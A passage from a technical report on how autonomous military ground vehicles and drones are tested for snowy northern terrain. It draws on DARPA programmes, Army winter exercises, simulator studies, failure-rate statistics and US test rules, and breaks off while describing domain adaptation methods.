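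The vehicles made 296 runs and covered 130 km in 110 hours, an average of about 440 m per run. By the end, the most reliable system typically crossed desert at 66 cm/s, about half walking pace, and drove 90% of the distance autonomously.

The evaluators measured human help by emergency stops per kilometre, the share of the distance driven autonomously, and the amount of data that operators sent to the vehicle. A developer who reported only one of these measures could leave out much of the help. For example, if a vehicle is heading for a thicket, pressing the emergency stop adds to the first measure, while taking over and steering around the thicket lowers the autonomous share. If the operator only sends a new point to drive towards, the help may show up only in the data volume.

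Emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22 over the programme. The data sent to the vehicles per unit of distance also fell, by a factor of 46, so more instructions from operators do not explain the drop in stops.

Vegetation remained difficult, and operators had to step in repeatedly except on dirt roads and fairly open ground. *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett and colleagues, 2007) describes two remaining perception problems. The software could not reliably distinguish a rock from a bush that the vehicle could push through, and the sensors did not reach far enough to keep the vehicle out of dead ends. According to Scientific American, mobile robots at that time could usually sense about 7.6 m ahead. A robot with that range would drive more than 12 m into a 20 m gap between thickets before detecting that the far end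 was closed.

The software of the time used hand-written rules to assess the ground, and Jackel and colleagues observe that such systems repeated the same errors. These failures in vegetation therefore came from algorithms and sensor range, not from learned models.

### Identical robots in LAGR

DARPA's next programme, Learning Applied to Ground Vehicles (LAGR), ran from 2004 to 2008 and brought in machine learning. Eight teams each received two identical 100 kg robots with stereo cameras, a GPS receiver and an inertial unit. About once a month, the teams sent their code to DARPA, whose testers ran it on a robot of the same design over a course about 100 m long. The testers changed the course each month so that teams could not tune their software to it.

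To allow for differences in difficulty, the testers also ran a fixed baseline program inherited from PerceptOR. They divided each team's average speed by the baseline's speed on the same course. If the baseline took 200 seconds and a team's program took 125, the team scored 1.6. To stay in the programme, a team had to score at least 1.1 on two of the last three tests of the first phase. All eight did, with scores from 1.2 to 2.2. The ratio measures progress well, but a team could score 2.2 while driving very slowly if the baseline barely moved.

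By the end of the programme, many teams had roughly tripled their average speed, and useful visual perception reached as far as 100 m. The software achieved this range mainly by analysing colour and texture, both of which snow changes greatly. Some robots could also learn quickly from a person who drove them by remote control and marked ground as safe or unsafe. One robot learned this way to drive over dead weeds but avoid bushes.

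The LAGR robots could only drive over solid obstacles up to about 5 cm high, so the tests measured perception and planning much more than grip or sinking.

### RACER's vehicles and experiments

RACER, which began in 2021, aimed for much higher speeds. It is developing a software "stack", a collection of algorithms, datasets and neural networks that engineers can install on different vehicles. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes two test vehicles, a two-ton wheeled one that steers like a car and a 12-ton tracked one that is skid-steered. The two therefore have to carry out the same steering command in very different ways.

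The programme held eight experiments. In the first, the smaller vehicles made more than 40 runs of about 3 km each on six desert courses, at up to 32 km/h, according to Army Technology. The second added steeper hills and slippery surfaces.

The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was the closest to PerceptOR's blind tests. The teams had never driven in the area or seen sensor data from it, and they got no practice before the official courses. They could improve their software only on site during the experiment. The vehicles completed more than 30 runs on courses 5 to 16 km long, covering over 240 km with nobody on board. Their top speed was 48 km/h, about 20 times PerceptOR's typical speed of 66 cm/s. DARPA reports equivalent performance at night.

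The larger vehicle also drove more than 48 km in Texas, but in a route-following mode meant to test its basic control, so that distance is weaker evidence that the software could choose a path.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes two Army trials that followed in late 2025. In October, engineers at Fort Hood used the larger vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield. In November, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at the National Training Center used the smaller vehicles as scouts.

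| Tests | Site | Conditions described |
|---|---|---|
| LAGR | Fort Belvoir, Virginia (about 70% of tests); Hanover, New Hampshire; San Antonio, Texas | Varied terrain and vegetation |
| RACER experiments 1, 3 and 8 | Fort Irwin, California | Desert, with rocks and bushes |
| RACER experiment 2 | Camp Roberts, California | Steep hills, slippery surfaces |
| RACER experiment 4 | Military training areas in Texas | Trees, bushes, ditches and creeks |
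| Army trial, October 2025 | Fort Hood, Texas | Minefield breaching |
| Army trial, November 2025 | National Training Center, Fort Irwin | Long-range scouting |

None of these sites is in boreal forest, and none of the accounts mentions snow. The two DARPA announcements do not name the sites of experiments 5 to 7. NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) describes how Carnegie Mellon University's team also practised on its own grounds in Pennsylvania and Ohio. Winters there and in New Hampshire can be snowy, but the team describes high grass, ruts and ditches.

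### Driving without GPS or a mapped route

RACER vehicles can drive without GPS or a route mapped in advance. DARPA says the software predicts what lies beyond the ground it can see and becomes more cautious when the evidence is incomplete. DARPA compares this prediction to a driver's expectation that the road continues over the top of a hill.

Good predictions can keep a vehicle out of ditches, but it also needs to know its position to reach a distant destination. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, spoke of robots that would scout 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. If a position estimate drifted by 1% of the distance travelled, it would be off by 150 m after 15 km, which could put the vehicle on the wrong track. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* presents RACER as an alternative to satellite navigation, but neither the article nor DARPA's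 announcement reports RACER's position error.

Vehicles that can drive without a mapped route may still use maps. Young told AFCEA about giving the robots map information on longer routes so that they could, for example, avoid being silhouetted on hilltops. Off-road maps contain less detail than city maps, and a supply vehicle using a map that doesn't record snow depth could drive into a drift.

### The claim that retraining takes a day

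Young also says that retraining a model for a new environment, which would normally take weeks, now takes a day. A unit with supply vehicles could therefore record its surroundings after arriving in the north and have an adapted model by the next day.

DARPA does not say which steps the day includes. Computing new network weights may take a few hours, but somebody has to drive through the new terrain first, and may also have to label the recordings and test the result. The announcement does not identify the method or give an error rate before or after retraining, although researchers have published adaptation methods with measured results.

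Experiment 4 would have been a good opportunity to test the claim, because the ground was new to both teams. Outsiders would need the intervention rates on arrival and after retraining, measured on courses the teams had not used to collect training data. If interventions fell from, say, ten per 100 km to four, some of that improvement might come from fixing software faults or learning the area's layout. Running the old model on the same courses, with the other fixes installed, would isolate the effect of retraining.

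Inside GNSS reports that DARPA used the final experiment to validate fast retraining. In its own announcement, DARPA says only that the experiment proved the perception architecture. Fort Irwin was also a poor site for testing adaptation to unfamiliar terrain, since two earlier RACER experiments were held there.

Even retraining a model within a day may be too slow in winter. During an Army exercise in Alaska in February 2026, the snow deepened by about 10 cm from one day to the next, and a blizzard arrived the day after. A model retrained on the first day's images would have been deployed in different conditions.

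### Successes without a count of attempts

DARPA wrote in 2024 that RACER's second phase had goals for higher average speed and fewer interventions, but its two announcements give neither the goals' values nor the intervention rates achieved. DARPA also reported more than 30 completed runs in Texas without giving the number attempted. The success rate would be at least 94% if the teams attempted 32 runs, but could be as low as about 50% if they attempted 60.

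Even with no one on board, a person could still stop or redirect the vehicle by radio. DARPA also says that the vehicles navigated complex terrain "without human intervention" in the final tests. That may be true of the drives it is describing, but the statement does not give the share of all drives that needed no intervention.

Companies have even more reason to publish successes. Overland AI (2026), which grew out of RACER research at the University of Washington, reported results from a month-long exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Its four vehicles resupplied a sniper team 8 km away, with one acting as a decoy, and three of them travelled 12 km to help move a command post. The company says the vehicles roughly halved the time needed to distribute supplies.

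These tasks resemble the supply run through a northern forest, and soldiers carried them out against a live opposing force. But the company does not say how many missions the vehicles attempted, how often anyone intervened, or how it measured the time saved. An Army account could have similar gaps, since the Army also chooses what to release. PerceptOR's results are easier to interpret because its evaluators were independent and published the total distance and number of runs.

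### Drones in two winter exercises

In early 2025, soldiers of the US Army's 10th Mountain Division tried 144 new and experimental drones during a deployment that ended with an exercise in Germany. Breaking Defense's *Frozen drones and robotic mules* (2025) reports that a small Skydio quadcopter, which had flown for up to 20 minutes in warmer tests, stayed up for only four or five minutes. The cold had little effect on the battery life of the medium- and long-range drones, but freezing fog iced the propellers of one larger quadcopter, the Ghost X, and at times grounded it.

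The 11th Airborne Division, which is responsible for Arctic operations, told CBN that battery life in Alaska similarly falls by half or more. In Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026), the division's soldiers say many drones fly for ten minutes or less at full throttle below −20 °F (−29 °C). These are soldiers' estimates for different drones, not a controlled comparison. The division has had some success with heated chargers and insulated batteries.

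A short flight also gives navigation software less time to find the drone's position. In the earlier example of matching camera images to a satellite map, a change of season meant that the drone had to fly 7.6 km before one position stood out from the other candidates. A five-minute flight at 10 m/s covers only 3 km, so the drone would have to land before the software could locate it.

Roth (2026), in *11th Airborne Division Prepares to Test Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, announced that the division would test small drones on a large scale in its February 2026 exercise. Moerbe (2026), in *JPMRC 26-02 Coming of Age of the Arctic Combat Training Center*, reports that small drones in that exercise lacked power and endurance, and that high winds and poor visibility often kept them from finding or following the enemy. Much, perhaps most, of the reconnaissance information came from people and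 equipment on the ground. Defenders in fixed positions could return their drones to base and swap batteries more easily than units on the move could.

The weather would have limited any camera, however good its software. On 15 February, visibility fell to about 400 m. If contrast fades to 5% over that distance, a vehicle 300 m away keeps about 11% of its contrast against the snow. At 100 m it keeps 47%, so flying lower can help. Colonel Brian Weightman told CBN that his troops flew just above the treetops when weather grounded most other aircraft, and that 15 minutes was enough to find targets.

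Colonel Chris Brawley told Breaking Defense that strong wind, heavy snowfall and complicated tree lines made drone navigation difficult. He did not say whether a pilot or software was navigating, or whether the main problem was determining the drone's position, controlling it in wind or seeing the trees.

The ground vehicles in these exercises provide little evidence about autonomous driving. In Germany, a robotic "mule" carried ammunition behind soldiers walking through the woods, and they sometimes had to leave their planned route because the mule could not cross the terrain. In Alaska, deep snow cut off a supply area for 36 hours, but people were driving the vehicles. Brawley also described a unit that reached its planned position and found neck-deep snow. The planners had made the same kind of mistake as navigation software that relies on an outdated map.

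### GNSS jamming in the north

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that satellite receivers use. GPS satellites orbit at an altitude of roughly 20,000 km, and radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 km away reaches a receiver about a million times as strongly as an equally powerful transmitter on a satellite. Receivers can use antennas that suppress signals from near the horizon, where jammers on the ground usually are. In the far north, more of the satellites are low in the sky, so these antennas may suppress useful signals too.

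The Earth's curvature protects a ground vehicle more than it protects a drone. Over flat ground, an antenna 2 m high has a horizon about 5 km away, while a drone at 100 m has one about 36 km away. Hills and forest can shield the vehicle further.

Jacobs reports that GPS disruptions in Norway's Eastern Finnmark had become so routine by late 2024 that the country's communications regulator stopped counting them. Heidi Andreassen, whose company organises an annual test of equipment under interference on the Norwegian island of Andøya, believes the jamming comes from Russian systems protecting the Kola Peninsula. More than 100 companies attended the test in September 2025, with equipment ranging from antennas to atomic clocks.

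The regulator's figures are for signal disruptions, not failures of autonomous vehicles. Losing GPS may not affect a vehicle that finds its position by matching lidar scans to a map. A vehicle that falls back on wheel odometry and an inertial unit will drift. At the 3.6% average drift measured at Montmorency, it would be 180 m off after 5 km. Jamming starts this error, but wheel slip and a poor motion model determine its size.

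### Lessons from the war in Ukraine

Military planners in the north have studied Ukraine's drones closely, but the reports connecting northern forces with those drones contain little about autonomous navigation. Military Times describes Norwegian troops using the Skydio X10D, which Ukrainian forces also fly, in a NATO exercise in March 2026. Almost every Norwegian army unit had one. The Norwegians also flew a self-built first-person-view attack drone, which a pilot steers by watching live video. Because the pilot recognises the terrain and obstacles, a successful flight does not test a perception model.

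Jacobs argues that artificial intelligence is less useful in the Arctic because northern Scandinavia lacks the dense infrastructure and abundant data of eastern Ukraine. Fewer roads and buildings do give a camera less to recognise, and sparse communications limit what a central system can analyse. But a vehicle that navigates with its own sensors does not need a dense data network, and in forest its lidar can detect plenty of tree trunks. Jacobs gives no test results for any navigation system.

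### Sorting the reported failures

The following table groups the failures by cause, as far as the published details allow.

| Reported failure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| PerceptOR vehicles could not reliably distinguish bushes from rocks, and entered dead ends | Algorithm and short sensor range |
| A unit in Alaska found neck-deep snow at its planned position | Outdated map or plan (human planners) |
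| Small drones lost half or more of their flight time in Germany and Alaska | Hardware: batteries |
| The Ghost X could not fly in freezing fog | Hardware: ice on propellers |
| The robotic mule could not follow some routes | Hardware: limited mobility |
| American all-terrain vehicles stopped in northern Canada, and Swedish night-vision goggles cracked | Hardware: hydraulic fluid and aluminium casings |
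| Wind and poor visibility stopped drone reconnaissance in Alaska | Hardware limits and lost visual information, in unknown proportions |
| Wind, snowfall and tree lines made drone navigation difficult in Alaska | Not established |
| GPS disruptions in Eastern Finnmark | Jamming |

None of the reports identifies a learned model as the cause. This does not show that learned models coped well, because many of the drones had pilots and some never took off. Hardware failures can also hide software failures by shortening flights. Software that made one serious error per hour of flight would make about 75 errors in 100 flights of 45 minutes, but only about eight in 100 flights of five minutes. Better batteries could therefore reveal more navigation errors, even if the software stayed the same.

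Soldiers are also more likely to notice and report some causes of failure than others. A dead battery or an iced propeller is obvious in the field, but a mislabelled patch of snow may be found only when someone examines the recorded data. None of the exercise accounts describes such an examination, or a ground vehicle driving autonomously through snow as one did in the Laval group's trials.

### The trials planned for Minnesota

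The NORTH 27-1 trials, planned for Camp Ripley in March 2027, should provide more direct evidence about supply vehicles. According to UA.News, the Army is organising them for the 11th Airborne Division. Robots will carry supplies from a supply point to soldiers in the field and transport cargo across representative winter terrain. Evaluators will consider how much each robot can carry, how easily soldiers can load it, how well it handles slopes and obstacles, and how autonomous and technically mature it is.

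The Army is right to caution that the trials will not replace testing in the Arctic. The Washington Times (2026) notes that subzero temperatures lasting for days are hard to reproduce outside the far north. Camp Ripley is also at about 46° north, slightly south of Montmorency, so GPS satellites pass much higher in the sky there than in northern Norway.

Army tests in Hawaii give another reason not to generalise from one site. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that some supply robots there lacked mobility or were unstable because they were top-heavy. An Army official said a robot that struggled in Hawaii's jungle could still be useful in Europe. Conversely, a robot that does well on packed snow in Minnesota could sink in deeper, looser snow farther north.

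The Minnesota trials are open to both remotely operated and autonomous vehicles, so a successful delivery will be evidence about autonomous navigation only if the Army reports how much of the route a person steered.

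## Simulation, acceptance tests and the statistics of rare failures

The robots at Camp Ripley will face whatever snow Minnesota has in March 2027, and engineers can't recreate the same blizzard for another test. In a simulator, they can repeat a condition thousands of times, change one thing at a time and know exactly where every obstacle is. The usefulness of the results depends on how closely the simulated ground, weather and sensors behave like the real ones.

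### How an off-road simulator works

A simulator runs in a loop. It calculates what each sensor would measure from the vehicle's current position and passes these readings to the navigation software. It then calculates where the software's steering and throttle commands would move the vehicle in the next fraction of a second.

In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin and colleagues describe MAVS, an off-road simulator from Mississippi State University. It builds the scene from small triangles and stores how strongly each material reflects different wavelengths, including the 905 nanometres used by the lidar. It produces camera images by tracing paths of light through the scene.

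A laser pulse widens as it travels. If it spreads by 3 milliradians (an illustrative figure), it is 9 cm wide at 30 m and can hit a leaf, a twig and the trunk behind them at once. The MAVS simulator therefore traces many rays for each pulse. Carruth and colleagues note that simulators built on common game engines omit this widening. The resulting error is small for walls and roads but can be large for vegetation.

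Simulated rain shortens the lidar's range and makes its distance measurements less accurate. Simulated dust is a cloud of particles with optical properties measured in the laboratory. It mainly makes the lidar measure the distance to the cloud instead of the object behind it.

MAVS represents soil strength with an index based on the pressure needed to push a cone into the ground. It predicts grip and resistance from this index and the load on each tyre, using equations fitted to earlier vehicle tests.

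A simulation also needs a model of how snow affects the vehicle's movement. *Decision Support Tools for Mobility Analysis over Snow, Ice, Frozen/Thawing Ground* (Shoop, 2019) presents one used at the US Army's cold-regions laboratory. The model divides a map into terrain units, each with a soil class, slope, snow depth and density, and frost or thaw depth. It then predicts how fast a given vehicle could cross each unit. Snow reduces traction and adds resistance, partly because the vehicle has to push it aside. In Shoop's example, a light wheeled vehicle could move well enough in summer and winter but not during the spring thaw.

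### Rain, dust and soft soil at Mississippi State

Carruth and colleagues used MAVS to study a light off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR-D4. The vehicle's task was to drive down a straight lane, steer around one obstacle and reach the end.

The first phase consisted of 3,000 simulated runs at 10 m/s towards a barrier 1 m high and 2 m wide. The team compared three ways of detecting the barrier. Two used the same hand-written rule, one with points from lidar and the other with points from a stereo camera. The rule divides the ground into half-metre squares and marks a square as an obstacle if its highest and lowest points differ by more than half a metre. The third method was a neural network trained on thousands of simulated lidar scans.

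The team then added rain of up to 28 mm per hour, placed dust of varying thickness in front of the barrier, or introduced errors into the sensors and the vehicle's position. Because the true scene is known in simulation, they could measure the error at each stage, from the lidar points to the obstacle map to the path. Most of these errors cannot be measured directly on a real vehicle.

The vehicle failed in 6.5% of all trials and in less than 1% of those without added errors. All three methods did worse as the rain grew heavier, and the stereo camera worsened by far the most. Carruth and colleagues attribute the stereo camera's high failure rate mainly to its distance errors at long range.

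The hand-written rule with lidar did better than the neural network. Distribution shift could explain this if the network was trained only on scans from dry conditions, since rain would then be new to it and the rule was not trained on data. But the two also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not establish the cause of the gap.

The errors at each stage were poor predictors of whether the vehicle would fail. Errors in the lidar points were only weakly related to errors in the obstacle map, although errors in the vehicle's position clearly made the map worse. This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' argument that an error matters only if it changes what the vehicle does.

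In the second phase, the team did 100 runs of each combination of three planners, six speeds, nine obstacle widths and two soils, for a total of 32,400 runs across 324 combinations. Two of the planners hit the obstacle more often at low speed. The obstacle stood in the middle of the lane, so left and right were equally good, and these planners sometimes settled on a side too late. The third planner included a penalty for switching sides and usually settled on one earlier. Soft soil had no effect on the failure rate.

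### Checking the simulator in the field

The team checked the simulator by driving the real vehicle towards a cardboard box on a gravel road, 50 times at each of four speeds from 5 to 11 m/s, and recreating the runs in MAVS. Average speeds matched well and the paths had similar shapes, but the real vehicle swerved wider.

The real vehicle failed in 10 or 12 of its 200 runs (the paper's total for the fastest speed disagrees with its list of causes), while the simulated vehicle never failed. Carruth and colleagues attribute most of the real failures to the positioning system, which sometimes calculated a wrong heading at startup. The simulator did not model that fault. A simulator can therefore reproduce a vehicle's ordinary driving but miss the failures that an acceptance test is meant to count.

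Some of the agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. At 5 m/s, the real vehicle passed the box on the left in 48 of 50 runs, probably because its two GPS units were slightly misaligned. After the team added a misalignment to the simulator, the simulated vehicle also passed on the left in 48 of 50 runs. This supports the explanation, but a simulator adjusted to match one set of field data needs to be tested against new data.

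The soft-soil trials took place in a recently tilled rice field after heavy rain. The vehicle completed all 50 runs at 5 m/s without a failure, but the team managed only four at higher speeds before summer dried out the field. In those four runs, the vehicle was much slower than the MAVS simulator predicted. It had cut ruts 8 to 15 cm deep and carried up to 45 kg of mud. MAVS did not model the ruts, and the soil equations assumed undisturbed ground. The vehicle could not easily steer out of the ruts, which may have made the task easier by keeping it on a path that had already worked.

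The team could not recreate the rain and dust outdoors, so those results have no field check.

### Snow and vegetation that the models leave out

None of the Mississippi State runs involved snow. In 2019 Shoop listed deep snow, peat, the effects of vegetation on movement, and sensor performance on cold terrain as gaps in the Army's mobility models. Developers may have filled some of these gaps since, but the field results show why that is hard to do.

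Depth and density do not fully describe snow. A model that assumes denser snow is firmer would have predicted better grip at Montmorency in April than in November, but grip was worse in April.

Snow also changes as vehicles drive over it. The first vehicle may pack it into a firm track for the next one or, if the snow is too loose, leave a trench. A simulator that resets the surface after each run, as MAVS did with the soil, cannot represent either effect on a route that a supply vehicle repeats all winter.

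For vegetation, a simulator needs to reproduce lidar echoes accurately and also model whether the vehicle can push through a bush. Without the second, a planner that always avoids bushes and one that drives into them will get the wrong scores.

### Writing an operational design domain for ground without roads

An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a self-driving car, it can name types of road, speed limits and weather. A forest has no such categories, so engineers have to describe the ground in quantities that someone can measure. For the supply vehicle, the domain might look like this, with invented limits:

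| Condition | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | Up to 20% | Elevation map, inertial unit |
| Snow depth | Up to 40 cm | Measurements along the route |
| Snow type | Packed, or fresh and cohesive | Strength test on the day |
| Ground under the snow | Peat only when frozen | Drilling or temperature records |
| Vegetation | Up to 500 trunks per hectare | Aerial survey |
| Light and visibility | Day or night, visibility of at least 300 m | Lidar measurement while driving |
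| Temperature | −20 °C to 25 °C | Thermometer |

Snow has two limits because grip depends on its type as well as its depth. Peat needs its own limit because, according to Shoop, tracked and light wheeled vehicles could cross it only when it was frozen.

Average trunk density does not show where trees stand close together. At 500 trunks per hectare, each tree has an average of 20 m² of ground, so trees in a regular grid would be about 4.5 m apart. Real trees grow in clumps, so a robot 1.5 m wide could meet gaps it cannot pass in a forest that meets the density limit. The domain might therefore also need to specify a minimum gap along the planned route.

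A limit gives protection only if someone can check it. The vehicle's sensors can measure slope and visibility as it travels, but someone has to test snow strength separately.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose engineers divide each of the seven conditions into four levels, such as snow depths of 0, 10, 25 and 40 cm. That makes 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations. If each needs 50 runs and a team completes 20 runs a day, the tests take about 112 years, not counting time spent waiting for the right weather. An eighth condition with four levels would quadruple the number of tests.

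Fifty runs per combination is also a small sample. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This is still 5% when p is 5.8%, so a perfect score does not rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%. Carruth and colleagues likewise concluded that 50 trials are too few to measure failure rates below 5% precisely.

Engineers can shorten the list by testing every pair of levels instead of every full combination. About two dozen well-chosen set-ups are enough to pair every snow depth with every slope, every slope with every temperature, and so on. This finds failures caused by two conditions together, but can miss one that occurs only when three combine, such as low sun, smooth snow and a sharp turn.

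The choice of levels can also hide a failure. In the second phase at Mississippi State, one planner had particular trouble with obstacles 0.7 m wide. A team that tested only the narrowest and widest obstacles would have missed this.

### What four interventions in 18.8 km can show

Field trials with few failures give only a rough estimate of how often a vehicle fails. The Laval group's 2021 trials had four interventions in 18.8 km, or 0.21 per km. To work out the uncertainty, statisticians usually assume that failures occur independently and at a constant rate r per kilometre. The probability of exactly k failures in L km is then

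e^(−rL) · (rL)^k / k!

The exact 95% interval is 0.06 to 0.54 interventions per km, or between one every 17 km and one every 1.8 km. At the lower rate, the expected number over 18.8 km is 1.09, and the probability of four or more is 2.5%. At the upper rate, the expected number is 10.24, and the probability of four or fewer is 2.5%.

On a 5 km supply run, the vehicle has an estimated 35% chance of arriving without help, with an interval of 7% to 75%. The data are therefore compatible with a vehicle that nearly always needs rescuing and with one that usually arrives. Counting only localization failures, which leaves out the dead battery, lowers the estimated failure rate to 0.16 per km, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.47.

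### How far a vehicle must drive without failing

A trial with no failures does not show that the rate is zero. With a constant rate r, the probability of driving n km without a failure is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n clean kilometres show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about

3 / n

A vehicle must drive 300 km without a failure to show that it fails less than once per 100 km. At the pace of the 2021 trials, that would take about 110 hours of driving, or 16 campaigns of the same size. One failure raises the required distance to about 474 km.

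This test would reject about one in four vehicles that are ten times better than required. Such a vehicle needs help only once in 1,000 km and has a 74% chance of completing 300 km without a failure. More bad vehicles would pass a shorter test.

The RACER vehicles drove just over 240 km in Texas with nobody on board. Even if no one had intervened, that distance would only have been enough to show an intervention rate below about one per 80 km, and only for that terrain and season.

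### Why a change of season breaks the calculation

Both calculations assume that every kilometre carries the same risk. Suppose a vehicle fails 0.002 times per km on bare summer tracks and 0.2 times per km in deep snow. It has a 55% chance of driving 300 km in summer without a failure. If it does, it will seem to fail less than once per 100 km, but it has only a 14% chance of driving its first 10 km in deep snow without a failure.

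Mixing the seasons does not solve this. If only 15 of the 300 failure-free kilometres are in deep snow, they show only that the failure rate in deep snow is below 3/15 per km, or one every 5 km. To show a rate below one per 100 km in deep snow, the vehicle has to drive all 300 km there without a failure.

The failure rate seems not to have been constant in the 2021 trials, because all three localization failures happened on the same day. If the robot had driven equal distances on each of the five days and the failures had been independent, the probability of all three falling on one day would have been 4%. Two of them were failed starts at the same place on the same morning, so they were probably one problem counted twice. With fewer independent failures, the true uncertainty is wider than the exact interval.

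New software also changes the failure rate. If engineers fix a fault after 200 km, the vehicle drives the last 100 km on different software, and they can add the two distances together only if they can argue that the fix did not break anything else.

### What American rules require for unfamiliar conditions

The US military uses developmental testing to find faults while engineers are still building a system, and operational testing to check whether the system can do its job in realistic use. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out the detailed rules for operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. It implements a broader instruction of the same date, which replaced conflicting parts of an older one, according to the *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024) from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university.

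The manual requires an independent test set that the developers never see. It must share no examples with the training data, represent operational conditions and include out-of-distribution samples to show how the system performs when its surroundings change. Testers must also define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, and give evidence and reasons for its expected performance across that range. After the system enters service, they must help detect data drift, a change in the inputs over time, promptly.

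A few snowy images could satisfy the manual's wording on out-of-distribution samples for a supply vehicle trained in summer. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place of use, but it sets no minimum for either. It also sets no test distance or maximum failure rate, so testers have to decide for each system how much evidence is enough.

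The rules on data fit learned models best. A lidar map recorded in November is not training data, so its failure in March would have to be caught by the requirement for evidence across the full range of conditions. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. It would therefore not cover a controller trained like the one in the walking robot ANYmal.

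Testers who use simulation have to check how faithfully it represents both the system and its environment. The Mississippi State results suggest checking failures separately from speed and path.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives non-binding advice on developmental testing. It covers both hand-written rules and machine learning, and warns that components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect will perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. Its recommended methods include automated searches for the boundary between success and failure, which need fewer runs than testing every combination, and runtime assurance, which monitors the system while it operates.

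A better-known directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a new review of autonomous weapons that need senior approval if their intended environment changes beyond what officials originally approved. An armed vehicle approved for desert might therefore need another review before going to the Arctic. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it would not require a review for a supply vehicle with the same navigation software.

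The January 2023 edition was still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, in August 2026. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the update has appeared.

### NATO's work on mobility

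The two NATO groups that Shoop names deal with a narrower question, vehicle mobility. One worked on standards for the next version of the alliance's mobility model, which predicts where vehicles can drive and how fast. The other looked at ways to assess the mobility of autonomous ground vehicles. Mobility models could help set the slope, soil and snow limits of an operational design domain. They do not test whether a perception model recognises the ground in front of the vehicle, so an ally relying on them would still need separate evidence about the perception software.

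### Pressure to test faster

American policy is also moving towards quicker trials. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Testing and evaluation are among the possible obstacles the board is meant to remove, so it may be able to waive some of the manual's requirements.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that in October 2026 the leaders of Project Agincourt, a new Pentagon programme for autonomous systems, wrote that the military would choose which systems to buy in large numbers based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a joint task force will handle operational testing.

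Exercises expose vehicles to soldiers, weather and opponents that a test track lacks. But an exercise in which a robot completes ten supply runs of 5 km without help adds only 50 km of failure-free driving. At 95% confidence, the robot could still fail as often as once every 17 km on average, even if snow conditions stay constant.

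## Experiments with retraining and adaptation to new terrain

When a vehicle performs poorly in snow tests, engineers can keep it out of snow or try to adapt its software. Researchers have tried four main ways of adapting the machine-learning components.

| Approach | What it needs from the new terrain | When the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | Recordings of similar terrain, usually with labels | Before the vehicle arrives |
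| Synthetic or altered images | Nothing, if the artificial weather is realistic enough | Before the vehicle arrives |
| Feature alignment | Unlabelled images | After someone has recorded the terrain, before the vehicle drives alone |
| Learning while driving | The vehicle's own measurements, sometimes after a short demonstration | During the drive |

Broadening the training data to include snow is the most direct remedy, but it is slow. RACER's claimed one-day retraining would shorten only part of the work.

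### Adding artificial weather to images

Engineers can augment training data by adding artificial snow or fog to summer photographs and keeping the existing labels. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measured how much this helps. They added artificial weather to each image in steps of 2.5% until a detector's output changed. They defined the detector's robustness as the average strength at which this happened over all images.

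Researchers compared four versions of a detector that Oxford Brookes University's autonomous racing team had built to find the cones marking a track. The first version had no training on bad weather and scored 83.9%, averaged over seven kinds of weather and lighting. The second, trained on artificial weather, scored 89.6%. The team then trained two more versions, adding more synthetic images and later natural images of bad conditions. Both scored slightly lower than the second version but higher than the first.

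The detector's robustness to sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5% in the second version, but its robustness to snow was 72.4% in the first version and no higher than 69.7% in the later ones. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the detector gained less from each round of training and may have forgotten some of what it had learned.

The snow result is uncertain. When the researchers tested four general-purpose detectors on images with artificial snow, the detectors' confidence dropped sharply at the lightest setting and then recovered as the snow grew heavier. They attribute the sudden drop to the image-altering software. They also used only 100 racetrack images and compared each detector's output with its own output on the clear image, so a detector that made the same mistake on both the clear and snowy images would count as robust.

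A more basic limit for a supply vehicle is that artificial snow changes how the ground looks but not whether the vehicle can cross it. The label "cone" stays correct when artificial snow is added, but a metre of real snow can trap a vehicle on a previously safe track, which makes the track's old label wrong. ANYmal's training avoided this problem because the simulator altered the robot's height readings while keeping a record of the true ground.

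### Aligning features between summer and winter

Feature alignment, a common form of domain adaptation, uses real winter images but no winter labels. One network turns each image into features, and a second predicts from those features whether the image came from summer or winter. Engineers train the first network to produce features that let a classifier label summer images correctly but keep the second network from identifying the season. If this training removes the seasonal differences from the features, the classifier may also work on winter images.

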